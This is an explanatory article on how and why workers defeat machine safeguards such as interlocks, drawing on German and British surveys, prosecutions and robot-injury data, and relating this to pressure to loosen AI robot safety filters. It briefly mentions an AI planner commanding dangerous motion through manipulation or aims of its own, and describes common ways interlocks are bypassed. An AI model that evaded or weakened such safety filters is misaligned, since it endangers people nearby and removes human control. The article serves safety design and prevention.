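# Defeat of machine safety devices and the pressure to loosen robot safety filters

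## What does it mean to defeat a safety device or loosen a robot's safety filter?

Machines that can crush, cut or strike people have devices to protect them, such as doors, switches, light beams and speed limits. Workers often disable these devices, usually because the devices stop or slow the job. Robots controlled by artificial intelligence (AI) can have a software version of these devices, called a safety filter, which checks each motion before the robot makes it and overrides the dangerous ones. The people who operate, install and sell these robots can weaken the filter, and they have much the same reason to do so.

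On 15 January 2013, an engineer at the Swan Mill Paper Company, which makes paper products in Swanley, England, wanted a better look at a wrapping fault. He bypassed the safety switch on a door that was in his way, and the machine trapped his hand and injured his fingers. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, prosecuted the company. According to Controls Drives Automation's *Bypassed interlock leads to prosecution* (2015), the company had known that its engineers used keys to override the guards when diagnosing faults. The door was designed to keep everyone out while the machine was running, but that is presumably when a wrapping fault is easiest to see.

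### Guards, interlocks and modes

Most of the vocabulary comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes the main standards for machine builders. In its general standard on machine safety, ISO (2010) uses *safeguard* for any guard or protective device. A *guard* is a physical barrier that forms part of the machine, such as a casing, a screen or a door. A *protective device* is any other safeguard, such as a light beam that stops a press when a hand breaks it, or a control the operator must hold with both hands.

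An *interlock* is a protective device that keeps a machine's dangerous functions from running under certain conditions, generally while a guard is open. On a typical machine tool, the guard is a sliding door and the interlock is a switch on the door's frame. Opening the door during a cut triggers a stop, and closing it does not by itself restart the cutter.

To *defeat* a safeguard is to make it ineffective. In the final draft of its standard on interlocks, ISO (2024) applies the word to reasonably foreseeable actions, done by hand or with "readily available objects" such as screws, needles, sheet metal, coins, adhesive tape, string and wire. Removing the switch with a screwdriver counts, as does using a spare key that nobody controls. The Swan Mill engineers were doing something close to the latter.

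An *operating mode* is a state of the controls that determines who or what can start a motion, how fast the motion can be and which safeguards are active. *ISO 10218-1:2025*, a summary of the current robot standard by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), lists three modes for industrial robots: automatic, manual reduced speed and manual high speed. In manual mode, a trained worker programs the robot from a portable control unit, sometimes within reach of the arm. *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual for inspectors from the US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, gives a speed limit of 250 millimetres per second for this work.

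A cap of this kind is a *safety-rated speed limit*, which a dedicated safety function enforces regardless of the speed set in the robot's program. *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article from the machinery-safety software company IBF Solutions, lists reduced speed among the mandatory functions of an industrial robot installation. The limit can be set to any value up to 250 millimetres per second.

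Manufacturers also sell *cobots*, industrial arms designed to work near people without a fence. They rely mainly on two methods. *Speed and separation monitoring* slows or stops the arm as a person gets closer. *Power and force limiting* keeps the arm slow or weak enough that a collision stays below injury limits. ISO (2025) avoids the term "collaborative robot" on the grounds that only a whole application can be collaborative. For example, an arm that is harmless when holding a foam block can be dangerous when holding a blade.

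### The layers of an AI-driven robot

Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to clear the table. The *planner*, often a large AI model, turns the request into steps, such as picking up the glass and carrying it to the sink. A *learned policy*, a controller trained on data such as recorded demonstrations, turns camera images and joint positions into small motions. The *safety filter* passes, changes or replaces each proposed motion. *Motor control*, the bottom layer, converts the result into currents that drive the joints.

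The boundaries vary from robot to robot. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses a single vision-language-action model, which turns a written instruction and camera images into motion commands, to do much of the work of both planner and policy. A filter then checks each command just before the arm executes it, leaving safe commands alone and changing unsafe ones by the smallest amount that keeps the arm clear of obstacles.

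A safety filter has to look ahead, because a failure can become unavoidable before it happens. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) gives the example of a drone flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it, which is already unsafe even though it has not crashed. The paper uses *safe set* for a region of situations from which the robot can avoid failure for all future time, and the filter's job is to keep the robot inside such a region. Any guarantee holds only within an *operational design domain*, the conditions under which the designers' safety assumptions are true, such as the terrain, the weather and how people nearby behave.

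*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) describes filters that, instead of adjusting a command, switch to a backup controller whenever they cannot certify that the robot could recover from the learned action. The paper deliberately places its own filter outside the learned software. That placement matters for the case that most worries safety researchers, a *misbehaving planner*, which commands dangerous motion because of an error, manipulation by somebody, or aims of its own. Separate code is only part of the answer, because a shared failure in memory, power or the robot's estimate of its own position can disable the policy and its safeguards together, as *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, warns.

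A door switch has only two states, but a safety filter has numerical settings, such as how much clearance to keep, how early to slow down, and how much sensor error to assume. These settings largely determine its *conservativeness*, meaning how early and how strongly it intervenes. People can weaken a filter by changing these numbers, without tape or a screwdriver. To *loosen* a limit is to make it less strict through its settings or design while the safeguard stays in place and running.

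### Four ways protection weakens

**A worker defeats the device.** HSE's *Identifying the human factors associated with the defeating of interlocks*, a study of computer-controlled (CNC) machine tools in Britain, links the practice to setting up a job, testing a new program, deburring (taking off rough edges) and clearing swarf (metal chips from cutting). In most of these jobs workers have a reason to be close to the tool, and in some they also have a reason to want it moving.

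Court cases are similar. *Engineering firm prosecuted for guard interlock failings* describes a machinist who reached into a milling machine with a stick to clear swarf. His hand slipped and the cutter nearly severed his index finger. The switch on the access door had been dismantled for at least two years. SHP Online's *Engineering firm fined after worker suffered multiple injuries* reports that a bypass on a lathe's interlocks at a Rotherham firm let people move the guards aside during set-up. In May 2018 the workpiece caught a man's T-shirt and pulled him into the machine.

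The injured person may have had no part in defeating the safety device. In January 2022 a CNC machine at Mountfield CNC in Droitwich left a 65-year-old man paralysed from the chest down. HSE found that the interlocks were already out of action before the accident and that the company had failed to check its safeguards for tampering. The company pleaded guilty and paid an £18,000 fine. Machine Design's *Defeat the Interlock, Lose a Hand* describes another case, in which investigators concluded that a sensor had been bypassed before the machine was delivered, partly because the workers at the plant probably lacked the knowledge to do it.

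**Someone uses a permitted mode for the wrong job.** Manual mode is meant to let a programmer work near the arm, and OSHA cautions that some of the safeguards that protect people in automatic mode may be inactive in it. An operator who runs ordinary production in manual mode, to avoid clearing and closing the cell each time a part jams, hasn't broken anything but is using the mode for a purpose its designers did not intend. According to ANSI's summary, the robot standard calls for a mode selector that locks in each position, with a removable key or an access code. A key helps only if it isn't left in the switch.

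**An integrator or owner changes a setting within the allowed range.** An *integrator* is a company that designs and installs robot applications for factories. Integrators need adjustable settings because the hazard depends on the job. ISO (2025), the part of the robot standard that covers installed applications, contrasts a hot metal bolt, which is small but harmful, with a box of paper tissues, which is large but harmless. Safety filters also need adjustable settings. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) found that a clearance margin chosen for one payload may need retuning for another.

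An integrator can use the same access to fit the filter carefully to the job or, in a hurry, to reduce the safety margin until the complaints stop. A factory that raises its reduced-speed setting from 100 to 250 millimetres per second is still within the standard. According to IBF Solutions, designers can also depart from the default *performance level*, a grade of how reliably a safety function works, if they carry out and document a fuller risk assessment. The speed limit then stays the same, but the system that enforces it may fail more often.

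**The manufacturer ships a weaker default.** A robot's maker chooses the initial value of every setting and usually the range within which customers can change it. That choice mattered a great deal in the battery-recycling experiments. Three ways of drawing the forbidden zone gave markedly different results at small fixed margins, but similar trade-offs between safety and task success when the researchers tried each over its own range of margins. A manufacturer that wants a smoother demonstration can therefore cut the margin and still truthfully advertise the filter. Fewer rules apply outside industry. The ISO robot standard excludes consumer products and service robots that the public can reach, so its 250 millimetre ceiling does not apply to a robot sold for the home.

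The ways differ in what an inspector can find. Defeat leaves a taped switch, a missing part, or a door that slides open while the cutter turns, though somebody still has to look, as the two years at the milling machine show. If a robot is in the wrong mode, the selector shows it. After a change of setting, every guard is in place and the filter is running, but the robot moves faster or comes closer. The only trace is a number in the configuration, which means little without the earlier number for comparison. OSHA's manual suggests monitoring the *checksums* of safety parameters, short codes computed from the settings, as a quick way to tell whether anything has changed since the last inspection.

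Even that check does not detect a weak factory default. The robot never had a stricter value, so the code matches from the first day on.

The official vocabulary has a similar gap. ISO defines defeat as disabling or bypassing an interlock, and *reasonably foreseeable misuse* as predictable use in a way the designer did not intend. These terms cover taping down a switch or running a machine in the wrong mode, but not choosing a permitted setting or selling one.

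### Why a strict filter invites loosening

Some loosening is justified, because a filter can be too strict and someone has to be able to correct it. Hsu and colleagues point out that a robot can avoid collisions by never moving, but some customers may then return it. They also give the less extreme example of early self-driving prototypes that took the off-ramp after failing to merge onto a moderately busy highway.

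A filter that can contain a misbehaving planner must also sometimes stop a well-behaved one. Hsu and colleagues define a perfect, "least-restrictive" filter that a careful planner would rarely trigger, because it overrides only actions that would take the robot straight out of the largest possible safe set. But building one requires an accurate account of everything the robot and its surroundings might do. Practical filters use smaller safe sets and allow for bad cases, such as the camera misjudging a distance or a person stepping sideways. Usually these do not happen, so the stop looks pointless to whoever is waiting for the robot.

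A filter of this kind also relies only on the motion. A knife moving towards a person's hand may be part of a handover or the start of an injury, and the arm moves identically in both cases for most of the path. A setting that allows the handover therefore also allows most of the motion that leads to the injury.

A safety filter's interventions are more disruptive when the robot runs a learned policy. Huang and colleagues observe that a correction can push the robot into situations missing from its training data, where its next actions become unreliable and the task fails. The owner may see the robot hesitate and then drop a glass.

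That makes the case for loosening persuasive nearly every time. The planner has run without trouble for months, the stops have all been false alarms, and a few centimetres less clearance would finish the job. All of this can be true and still be weak evidence about what will happen when an outsider manipulates the planner or it meets a situation nobody foresaw. The filter will then need those same few centimetres to prevent a collision. The central question is whether filters in general-purpose robots will still be strict enough by then, after operators, integrators and manufacturers have each had reasons to adjust them.

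## How often are safety devices on industrial machines defeated?

Factory machines had removable guards and switches long before robots had safety filters, so they are the obvious place to check how often people weaken protection. Nobody has counted, but German accident insurers have twice asked safety specialists and others for estimates, and these are the best figures available. In 2004, respondents estimated that people had defeated more than a third of the protective devices on metalworking machines. Between 2020 and 2022, a different group from many industries estimated that about a quarter of machines had a defeated safeguard. Both figures are rough, and neither is specific to robots.

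### The 2006 study of metalworking firms

German firms insure their workers against accidents through public bodies organised by industry, which also send out inspectors. By the early 2000s the inspectors were reporting a growing number of severe accidents on machines with defeated safeguards, but the accident statistics had no code for this. The project that followed produced HVBG's *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* ("Defeating of safeguards on machines", 2006). HVBG, the insurers' federation, has since become part of DGUV, the German Social Accident Insurance.

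According to the study's main text, which DGUV now hosts, the researchers used two questionnaires because there were too many firms to visit them all. The metalworking insurers alone covered about 133,000. The short questionnaire asked for general estimates, and 940 people filled it in during 2004, many of them at the insurers' training centres. About 65% were inspectors or safety specialists. The rest were other course participants from factories and management, so the usual description of the group as around 1,000 experts is slightly overstated.

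On average, respondents estimated that 14.1% of protective devices were permanently defeated and another 22.7% temporarily, for the well-known total of just under 37%. Their answers varied widely. For the permanent share, the standard deviation (a measure of how far individual answers lie from the average) was 14.5 percentage points, about as large as the average. Safety specialists who worked in the firms gave a lower total (32%) than the insurers' inspectors (38%). It is hard to say which group was closer, because the specialists know their machines better but may be reluctant to think badly of their own firm, while inspectors see many firms but may mainly remember the bad ones.

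The 37% is a share of protective devices, although a later press release on DGUV's website applies it to machines ("at least 37% of all stationary industrial machines"). The questionnaire, which is in an annex on DGUV's site, asked respondents what percentage of the protective devices on machines they believed to be permanently defeated, and then asked the same about temporary defeat. *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006), an English account by three of the researchers, also gives both figures as shares of protective equipment.

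The share of devices defeated can differ from the share of machines with a defeated device, because a machine usually has several devices. If ten machines have four devices each and workers have defeated 15 of the 40 (37.5%), all 15 could be on just four machines, or every machine could have at least one. The share of machines with a defeated device could therefore be anywhere from 40% to 100%. This may be why the press release uses the words "at least", but the 2004 questionnaire had no question about the share of machines.

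Inspectors used the longer questionnaire to record individual machines when they found a defeated safeguard on a routine visit or an employee pointed one out. The project collected 202 cases. Since every machine had a defeated safeguard, the cases can't show how common defeat is, but they give a good idea of what it looks like. Machining centres, presses and computer-controlled lathes and milling machines made up 126 of the 202, and only five were robots or robot installations. Defeat was not limited to old equipment, since 58% of the machines dated from 1995 or later. About half carried the CE mark, a manufacturer's declaration that a product meets European requirements.

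The usual target was an electromechanical switch, often one on a guard. Defeating the device took about 12 minutes on average, and in three-quarters of cases nobody had to make or buy a tool. In more than two-thirds of cases the device stayed defeated during automatic production, although workers could have restored it quickly in 90% of them. Workers may therefore be able to hide defeats before an announced inspection. In 19 cases the manufacturer's service staff had shown people how to defeat the device, and ten machines had come with the means to do so, such as a code or a key.

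The 202 machines had a record of 27 accidents and 13 near-accidents, though the researchers could not attribute all of them to defeat alone. On a scale from 1 to 6, inspectors rated the danger from the defeat at 4.2 on average, and operators rated it at 2.5. Many of the operators' ratings were second-hand, because operators filled in their own part of the form in only 70 cases and inspectors filled it in for 96, sometimes with the operator's help. But the researchers found no significant difference between ratings given with and without the firm's employees.

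They also warned that the sample may contain too few cases of defeat in software, because inspectors mostly notice what they can see. This would make the results harder to apply to robot safety filters, which are software.

### The survey of 2020 to 2022

Some fifteen years later, DGUV's research institute ran a new survey, reported in DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*. It had 16 questions and took less than five minutes. The institute advertised it at safety trade fairs and seminars, in trade journals and on social media, and 839 people answered. Of the respondents, just under 70% were safety professionals, more than 70% had over ten years' experience, and more than half worked in or for firms with at least 250 employees.

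Respondents estimated that 27.2% of the machines in their firms had a defeated safeguard. The defeat was temporary, for a particular task, on 17.2% of machines and permanent on 10%. DGUV considers permanent defeat especially dangerous because it also endangers people who don't know about it. The total was highest in wood and metal firms, at 39.6%, compared with 22.4% in the chemical industry and 23.6% in the group that covers energy, textiles, electrical goods and media. Other sectors had too few respondents for a reliable figure.

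People defeat movable guards, such as interlocked doors, most often. Of the respondents, 45.4% said that this happened frequently or permanently, compared with 32.1% for fixed guards such as fences and 14.9% for protective devices such as light barriers, two-hand controls and pressure-sensitive mats. These are shares of respondents, so they don't show how many guards are defeated. The 2006 study also found that guards and their switches were the main problem and that people seldom defeated light curtains or laser scanners. According to DGUV, this is because workers find such devices less of a hindrance.

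When asked which tasks most often lead to defeat of safety devices, 63.3% of respondents named troubleshooting and clearing faults, 52.1% named setup and adjustment, and 51.1% named repair. Some machines have no mode that lets workers do these jobs safely.

Just over half of respondents (50.7%) reported at least one case in which a superior had known about a defeated safeguard, and only 16.9% could rule it out. About one in five (21.3%) had known manufacturers' staff to defeat safeguards while working at the respondent's firm, mostly during installation, test runs and commissioning. Several added that fitters had given instructions on how to do it, or that the machine had arrived with substitute actuators, spare parts that make a door switch behave as if the door were closed. DGUV is concerned that the customer's employees may take this as encouragement.

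Of the respondents, 25.7% reported an accident caused by a defeated safety device in their firm or the firms they supervise, and 27.1% reported a near-accident. DGUV treats a firm as tolerating defeat if a superior had known of it, and compared these firms with those in which no superior had known.

| | Firms that tolerate defeat | Firms that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Machines with a defeated safeguard | 33% | 22.9% |
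| Machines with a permanently defeated safeguard | 10.9% | 5.7% |
| Respondents reporting an accident due to defeat | 36.8% | 17.9% |

The last row would show a gap in accidents even if managers made no difference. A superior can know of a defeated safeguard only where somebody has defeated one. Superiors are also more likely to notice when it happens often, and an accident is one of the surest ways for them to find out. The gap therefore doesn't show that strict managers halve the number of accidents, though they may well help, and two-thirds of respondents named a clear commitment by management among the best ways to prevent defeat.

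Firm size further complicates the comparison. In firms with fewer than 50 employees, 59.1% of respondents said that a manager had known about the defeat, compared with 45% in large firms, and 37.1% of machines had a defeated safeguard, compared with 23.1%. However, the survey's figures on small firms appear inconsistent. The respondents who found defeat acceptable, at least in exceptional cases, supposedly all came from small firms. DGUV puts them at 18.6% of the total, but small firms supplied only 14% of respondents.

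### How far to trust the estimates, and whether things have improved

People who answer a questionnaire about defeated safeguards probably care about the subject more than most, perhaps because they have often seen safeguards defeated, and that would push the estimates up. Workers who restore a guard before the safety officer comes round would push them down. DGUV also seems to have averaged the answers without weighting them by the number of machines each respondent had in mind, in which case a workshop with ten machines counts as much as a plant with a thousand. The 27.2% is best read as the opinion of an average respondent, and DGUV notes that the answers varied widely here too.

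The drop from 37% to 27.2% doesn't show progress, because the first figure is a share of devices in metalworking and the second is a share of machines in many industries. The press release obscures this difference by giving both as shares of machines. Otto (2022), in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, an information sheet on the new survey with the same title as the old report, points out that the institute lifted the restriction to one sector. The closest match to the old sample is the 39.6% for wood and metal firms, which would suggest no progress, but it is no better as a comparison because it adds woodworking and still counts machines rather than devices.

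Respondents were asked to compare the present with ten years earlier. Of these, 57.3% thought that fewer machines now had defeated safeguards, 18.5% thought that more did, and 24.2% saw no change. This is the only direct evidence on the trend, and it relies on memory. Most respondents also work in accident prevention, so they may be inclined to believe that it has worked. Still, those who saw a decrease outnumbered those who saw an increase by about three to one, which is some evidence that defeat has become less common.

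### The estimate of 10,000 injuries a year

EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a news notice from a French organisation that follows workplace risks in Europe, attributes about 10,000 injuries a year to defeated safeguards and presents this as a result of the survey. However, no question in the survey could have produced that figure, and it does not appear in DGUV's full account of the results.

The number is at least eleven years older. *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Apfeld, 2011), the slides of a talk by one of the 2006 researchers, gives 10,000 accidents and eight deaths from defeat in Germany in 2008. The previous slide gives the experts' estimate that defeat causes 25% of machine accidents. Apfeld showed no calculation, but the order suggests that he took a quarter of that year's machine accidents. The insurers' *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen* (DGUV, 2021) similarly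 starts from the experts' "good quarter" and arrives at several thousand accidents a year.

The 2004 respondents estimated that, on average, 24.8% of accidents at machines were due to defeated safeguards. Their estimates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 24.6 points.

The accident total is uncertain as well. If 10,000 accidents were a quarter of the total, Germany had 40,000 machine accidents in 2008. The 2006 report counted 676,690 non-fatal machine accidents, from 1996 to 2000 according to the report and from 1998 to 2004 according to the press release. Even over the longer period, a quarter comes to about 24,000 a year. Apfeld must have used a narrower count or a smaller share, unless accidents had fallen steeply by 2008. The 10,000 figure may be the right order of magnitude, but it appears to be an opinion from 2004 multiplied by an accident total.

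### Robot injuries and deaths

There is not even an estimate of how often robot safeguards are defeated. The main American studies of robot accidents do not count defeated safeguards, and most of the records they used lack the detail needed to do so.

Sanders, Sener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, searched OSHA's reports of severe injuries and found 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022. Of these, 54 involved stationary robots, which mainly amputated fingers or broke bones in the head and torso. The other 23 involved mobile robots, which mainly fractured legs and feet. The researchers recommend guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect a single hand or foot. Their summary of the findings doesn't include a number for defeated safeguards, and they ask for more structured and detailed accident descriptions.

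Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched the national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless" and confirmed 41 deaths. In 32 of them, the robot made contact with the person while moving under its own power. At least 24 people died during maintenance. Where the records described the maintenance, it was mostly clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or finding a fault. These tasks are similar to the jobs in which the German respondents see the most defeat, which is consistent with defeated safeguards having played a part in the deaths. But people also have legitimate reasons to be inside the fence during maintenance, so the same pattern could appear even if defeated safeguards played no part.

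The descriptions mention a robot cell, cage or light curtain in 24.4% of cases, which is the closest they come to information on safeguards. A mention doesn't show whether the safeguard was working. Layne also describes a 1984 investigation in which a worker entered a die-casting robot's cell without shutting off the power, and the arm struck and killed the worker. An interlock may have been bypassed, or the entrance may never have had one.

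The largest collection of cases is in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026), which identified 1,076 claims to the state's compensation insurer. Most were for minor injuries, and 85% involved at most a week off work. Many did not involve a moving robot. About a fifth were strains, for instance from lifting parts, and a tenth were slips, trips and falls.

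Reviewers judged from each description whether the robot had been in a cage. They classed 13.9% of the claims as caged and 31.2% as uncaged, and could not tell for the remaining 54.8% because the descriptions are only one to three sentences long. Even a complete classification would not show how often fences are defeated, because an "uncaged" robot may be one that its owner runs without a fence on purpose or one whose fence somebody took down.

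Claims fell by 51% over the twenty years, while factories worldwide installed more and more robots. Suresh and colleagues think that newer safety standards may have contributed. That is plausible, but they lacked the reliable employee numbers needed to calculate a rate, and the data exclude most very large employers because they are self-insured.

Layne reported in 2023 that the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which runs the census of fatal injuries, was considering a separate code for robots. The code would make deaths involving robots easier to find, but it would not show whether the safety switch on the gate was working.

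## What makes people defeat a safety device, and can it be predicted?

German safety specialists see safety devices defeated most often during troubleshooting, setup and repair, when guards are most in the way. It should therefore be possible to predict defeat by asking, for each job people do on a machine, what they would gain if the guard were gone. The German accident insurers have had a formal method for this since 2011, and the international standard on interlocks includes it. The method is good at finding machines that nobody can use without defeating a safety device. It is unclear how well it predicts defeat on other machines, because nobody seems to have compared its ratings with what workers later did.

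### The assessment matrix

DGUV's research institute built the method on the 2006 metalworking study. DGUV's *Manipulationsanreiz von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (2011) ("The incentive to defeat safeguards on machines") argues that workers generally leave a safeguard alone if it doesn't hinder them, and that they are more likely to defeat it the more they would gain. If the designer forgot a task, such as setup, workers have to defeat the safeguard because the machine would otherwise be unusable.

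For each safeguard, the assessor lists every task it affects over the machine's life and the operating mode in which people do each task. *Stop manipulation*, a poster from the safety equipment maker Pilz, lists five modes: automatic, setup, test run, process monitoring and service. In process monitoring, a worker watches the machine run with few protective measures active, so this mode is allowed only under narrow conditions.

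The assessor then checks whether the mode permits each task and whether a worker can do it while the safeguard is working. If either answer is no, the incentive is "high" and the assessor moves on to the next task. Otherwise, someone who knows the machine well imagines it without the safeguard and scores each advantage, such as faster work or a better view, as 0 (none), + (slight) or ++ (clear). The incentive is "low" if every score is 0 and "present" if there is at least one plus.

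An invented example for the sliding door of a machine tool might look like this:

| Task | Mode | Does the mode permit it? | Possible with the door working? | Faster work | Better view | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loading a part | Automatic | Yes | Yes | 0 | 0 | Low |
| Clearing a fault | Automatic | Yes | Yes | ++ | + | Present |
| Testing a new program | Test run | Yes | No | – | – | High |

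The door's overall rating is its worst rating for any task, here "high". DGUV rules out averaging across tasks because a worker who defeats the door for one rare job may never restore it. According to DGUV's *A new app* (2018), which describes a version of the matrix for phones and tablets, a machine that fails either check is unsafe regardless of its other scores.

Suppose this machine has 30 faults in a shift, and clearing each one takes 90 seconds longer if the worker uses the door as intended, because the cutter has to stop and restart. The worker then loses 45 minutes of an eight-hour shift. The manufacturer could add a safe troubleshooting mode. Otto (2019), in *Preventing the defeating of protective devices*, lists what such a mode needs if the machine has to run with the guard open: no automatic control, less speed or power where possible, and an enabling device, which is a control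 the worker must hold for the machine to move. If this mode adds only 10 seconds per fault, the worker loses 5 minutes per shift.

The improvement hardly changes the matrix result. The ++ might become a +, but the rating is "present" in both cases, even though DGUV assumes that the likelihood of defeat is proportional to the benefit. An engineer choosing between two designs therefore also has to do the time calculation.

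A worker who loses only 5 minutes a shift may still be tempted to defeat the device. In the 2006 study, defeating a device took about 12 minutes on average. A worker would recover that time after eight faults at 90 seconds each, well within the first shift, or after 72 faults at 10 seconds each, during the third shift. Someone who cared only about time would therefore defeat the door on either machine. Otto accepts that design alone may not be enough, since even a very minor obstruction may lead to defeat at some point over a service life of 20 years or more.

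The same calculation works for a robot whose safety filter stops it 30 times a shift, and the robot's software can count the stops. But neither the matrix nor the calculation includes the danger the filter guards against.

### How good are the predictions?

DGUV's middle rating, "present", means only that a task needs a closer look. Whether anyone defeats the safeguard also depends on how much the obstruction bothers particular people and on whether the firm tolerates defeat.

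The "high" rating has better support. In the 2006 study, Apfeld and his colleagues looked at machines on which people had defeated a safeguard for automatic running or setup, and found that about 30 to 40% had no safe alternative. Those machines would have failed the second check, so an assessor could have predicted the defeat before delivery. The study can't show how accurate the matrix is for the others, because its sample included no machines on which an equally annoying guard had stayed in use.

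A Canadian trial has the same weakness. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* (2020) describes a broader tool for machines already in use. The tool was developed from a review that collected 72 possible incentives to bypass safeguards, covering ergonomics, productivity, the machine and its safeguards, behaviour and corporate climate. Five safety practitioners applied it to 37 activities on 18 machines in four Quebec factories and gave it a satisfaction score of 82% in a questionnaire. However, they had chosen machines on which people were already bypassing safeguards, so the trial could not show whether the tool predicts bypassing. A proper test would include machines with intact safeguards, and the assessors would not know which those were.

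### The British machine-tool study

HSE asked its own laboratory to find out why workers defeat interlocks on computer-controlled machine tools and how common this is in British engineering. The researchers interviewed operatives, supervisors and managers at a few small and medium-sized firms. Procter gives a detailed account in *How to design machine guards to deter defeating of interlocks*. He runs a company that makes machine guards, so he has an interest in concluding that better guards are the answer.

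HSE groups the influences on workers as predisposing, enabling and reinforcing, which are standard terms in health promotion. Predisposing influences are the beliefs and knowledge people already have. Enabling influences make the behaviour possible. Reinforcing influences are the rewards and reactions that follow the behaviour and encourage people to repeat it.

Most of Procter's examples fit these categories, though he does not sort them this way. Two beliefs were predisposing influences. Experienced machinists believed they could work safely without guards by keeping their distance and running the machine slowly, and some interviewees thought guards were there mainly to protect designers who wanted to claim compliance with the rules. Older machines and "semi-CNC" ones, such as manual machines with computer control added later, enabled defeat because their interlocks tended to be easier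 to defeat. HSE found that defeat was common on the semi-CNC machines in the sample. Defeat was also reinforced, because supervisors and managers often knowingly ignored it and some workers said they got more done when they could clear swarf without stopping, or deburr one part of a workpiece while the machine was cutting another.

Workers also complained that they could not see the cut properly, especially when testing a new program, and that swarf soon marked the clear panels. Large or awkward workpieces sometimes didn't fit behind the guard.

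Both managers and workers told the researchers that defeating safety devices was the norm. HSE warns that the study was small and may not generalise to users of these machines across British engineering. This warning matters most for the claim that defeat is the norm, which is an impression from a handful of firms. The reasons people gave for defeating the devices are more likely to hold elsewhere, since German operators gave many of the same ones.

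### The ISO procedure

The standard on interlocks, ISO 14119, requires designers to address the motive for defeat before they make defeat difficult. In Pilz's flowchart of the procedure, the designer first assesses the motivation to defeat the interlock, and the standard includes the German matrix for this assessment. If there is a motive, the designer removes or reduces it by changing the design or adding operating modes. The designer then takes measures against any defeat that is still foreseeable. This order makes sense because a tamper-resistant door that blocks the job still gives the worker a reason to find another way in.

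The simplest obstacle is placement. A worker can't easily bridge a switch that is out of reach or hidden behind a cover.

Coding is meant to stop people from using a substitute for a switch's *actuator*, the part on the door that operates the switch when the door closes. Some switches respond to any suitable piece of metal, but a coded switch responds only to an actuator with the right shape, magnet or radio tag. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the final draft of the current edition, defines coding as low-level if there are up to 9 possible codes, medium-level from 10 to 1,000, and high-level above that. Dyson (2015), in *Machinery interlock standard changes*, places simple magnetic switches in the low group and uniquely coded radio tags in the high group. A spare actuator may well work on a low-coded switch but almost certainly won't on a high-coded one. A worker can still unscrew the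 door's own actuator and tape it to the switch, so DGUV also recommends fixing the actuator so that nobody can remove it.

Monitoring makes defeat harder to keep up. Dyson mentions cyclic testing, in which the control system regularly checks that the interlock still responds. Engineering Update's *How to prevent operator bypass*, an article promoting a manufacturer's safety switches, describes a version that runs when the machine starts. A worker who has taped the actuator to the switch must untape it, return it to its original place for the test, and tape it up again. The test doesn't rule out defeat, but it adds work at every start-up to what would otherwise be a single 12-minute job.

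### Do people defeat safeguards to save time?

The 2006 study gives some support to the idea that defeat is a rational way to save time. Of the reasons given, 43% concerned time (22% faster work, 14% time or performance pressure, and 7% higher output). But these answers came from safety specialists and course participants, most of whom were explaining other people's behaviour. In the 202 recorded cases, about a quarter of the operators named faster work and higher productivity as the benefit. The report gives two counts of how often a better view of the process came up, one about a quarter of cases and the other 12%.

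The Apfeld team also asked how much the safeguard interfered with work, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 4 (very much). The obstructed view had the highest average, at 2.6, compared with 2.0 for slower work. The matrix covers this motive because it counts a better view as an advantage, but a time calculation like the one above will miss it. A window or a camera may therefore reduce the incentive to defeat the safeguard more than a faster restart would.

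Trading time against danger rationally also requires a fair idea of the danger, and operators in the 2006 study rated it much lower than inspectors did. Only 7% of operators felt unsafe at the machine. The researchers think that people don't weigh risks at all in tasks they do often, because the task feels harmless after many uneventful repetitions. The ratings are consistent with this, but they would look much the same if operators had considered the risk once and underestimated it. The researchers also assume that the inspectors' ratings are roughly correct, though nobody measured the danger independently.

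The evidence suggests that firms tolerate defeat more often than anyone pressures workers into it. According to Apfeld and his colleagues, 60% of operators said their firm tolerated defeat, 14% said it was expected of them, and 10% reported strong pressure from colleagues. Most (83%) saw a benefit for the firm. A worker who believes the employer gains and doesn't mind has little reason to stop, and in time the whole workshop may come to see defeat as normal.

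When people keep defeating a safety device, it is hard to tell whether they do it out of habit or because their original motive remains. The trade magazine SHP reports the prosecution of Mullins (Earby), an engineering firm in Jarrow, after an HSE inspector found deliberately defeated interlocks on four of its machines. HSE had served improvement notices on the firm after an inspection in 2008 and sent it a letter about similar problems in 2012. The workers may have been acting out of habit, or the guards may have been as much of a nuisance as before.

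Poor design probably causes the largest share of defeats. DGUV's *Prevent the defeating of safeguards* names shortcomings in the machine's safety concept as the most common reason. The machines without a safe alternative are clear cases, since their operators could not have worked safely even by taking more time. But DGUV also acknowledges that people sometimes defeat safeguards on machines that do have a safe mode, because the mode restricts them in some other way. The incentive to defeat a safeguard seems to explain fairly well which tasks and guards are at risk. Whether a particular worker acts on it, and whether anyone puts the guard back afterwards, depends more on managers, colleagues and how harmless the defeat feels.

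### Does lowering the incentive lower the rate of defeat?

No study appears to have measured whether people defeat a safeguard less often when it gets in their way less. The Quebec trial recorded satisfaction with the tool, and the two German surveys are too different for a before-and-after comparison. The German finding that people seldom defeat light barriers, which get in the way less than doors, suggests that they do. But a light barrier also has no actuator to tape to a switch, so it may simply be harder to defeat. Some operators in the 2006 study said what would remove their wish to defeat the safeguard, with about 11% asking for a better view and 8% for a new operating mode. The study did not track whether they stopped defeating the safeguard once they had what they asked for.

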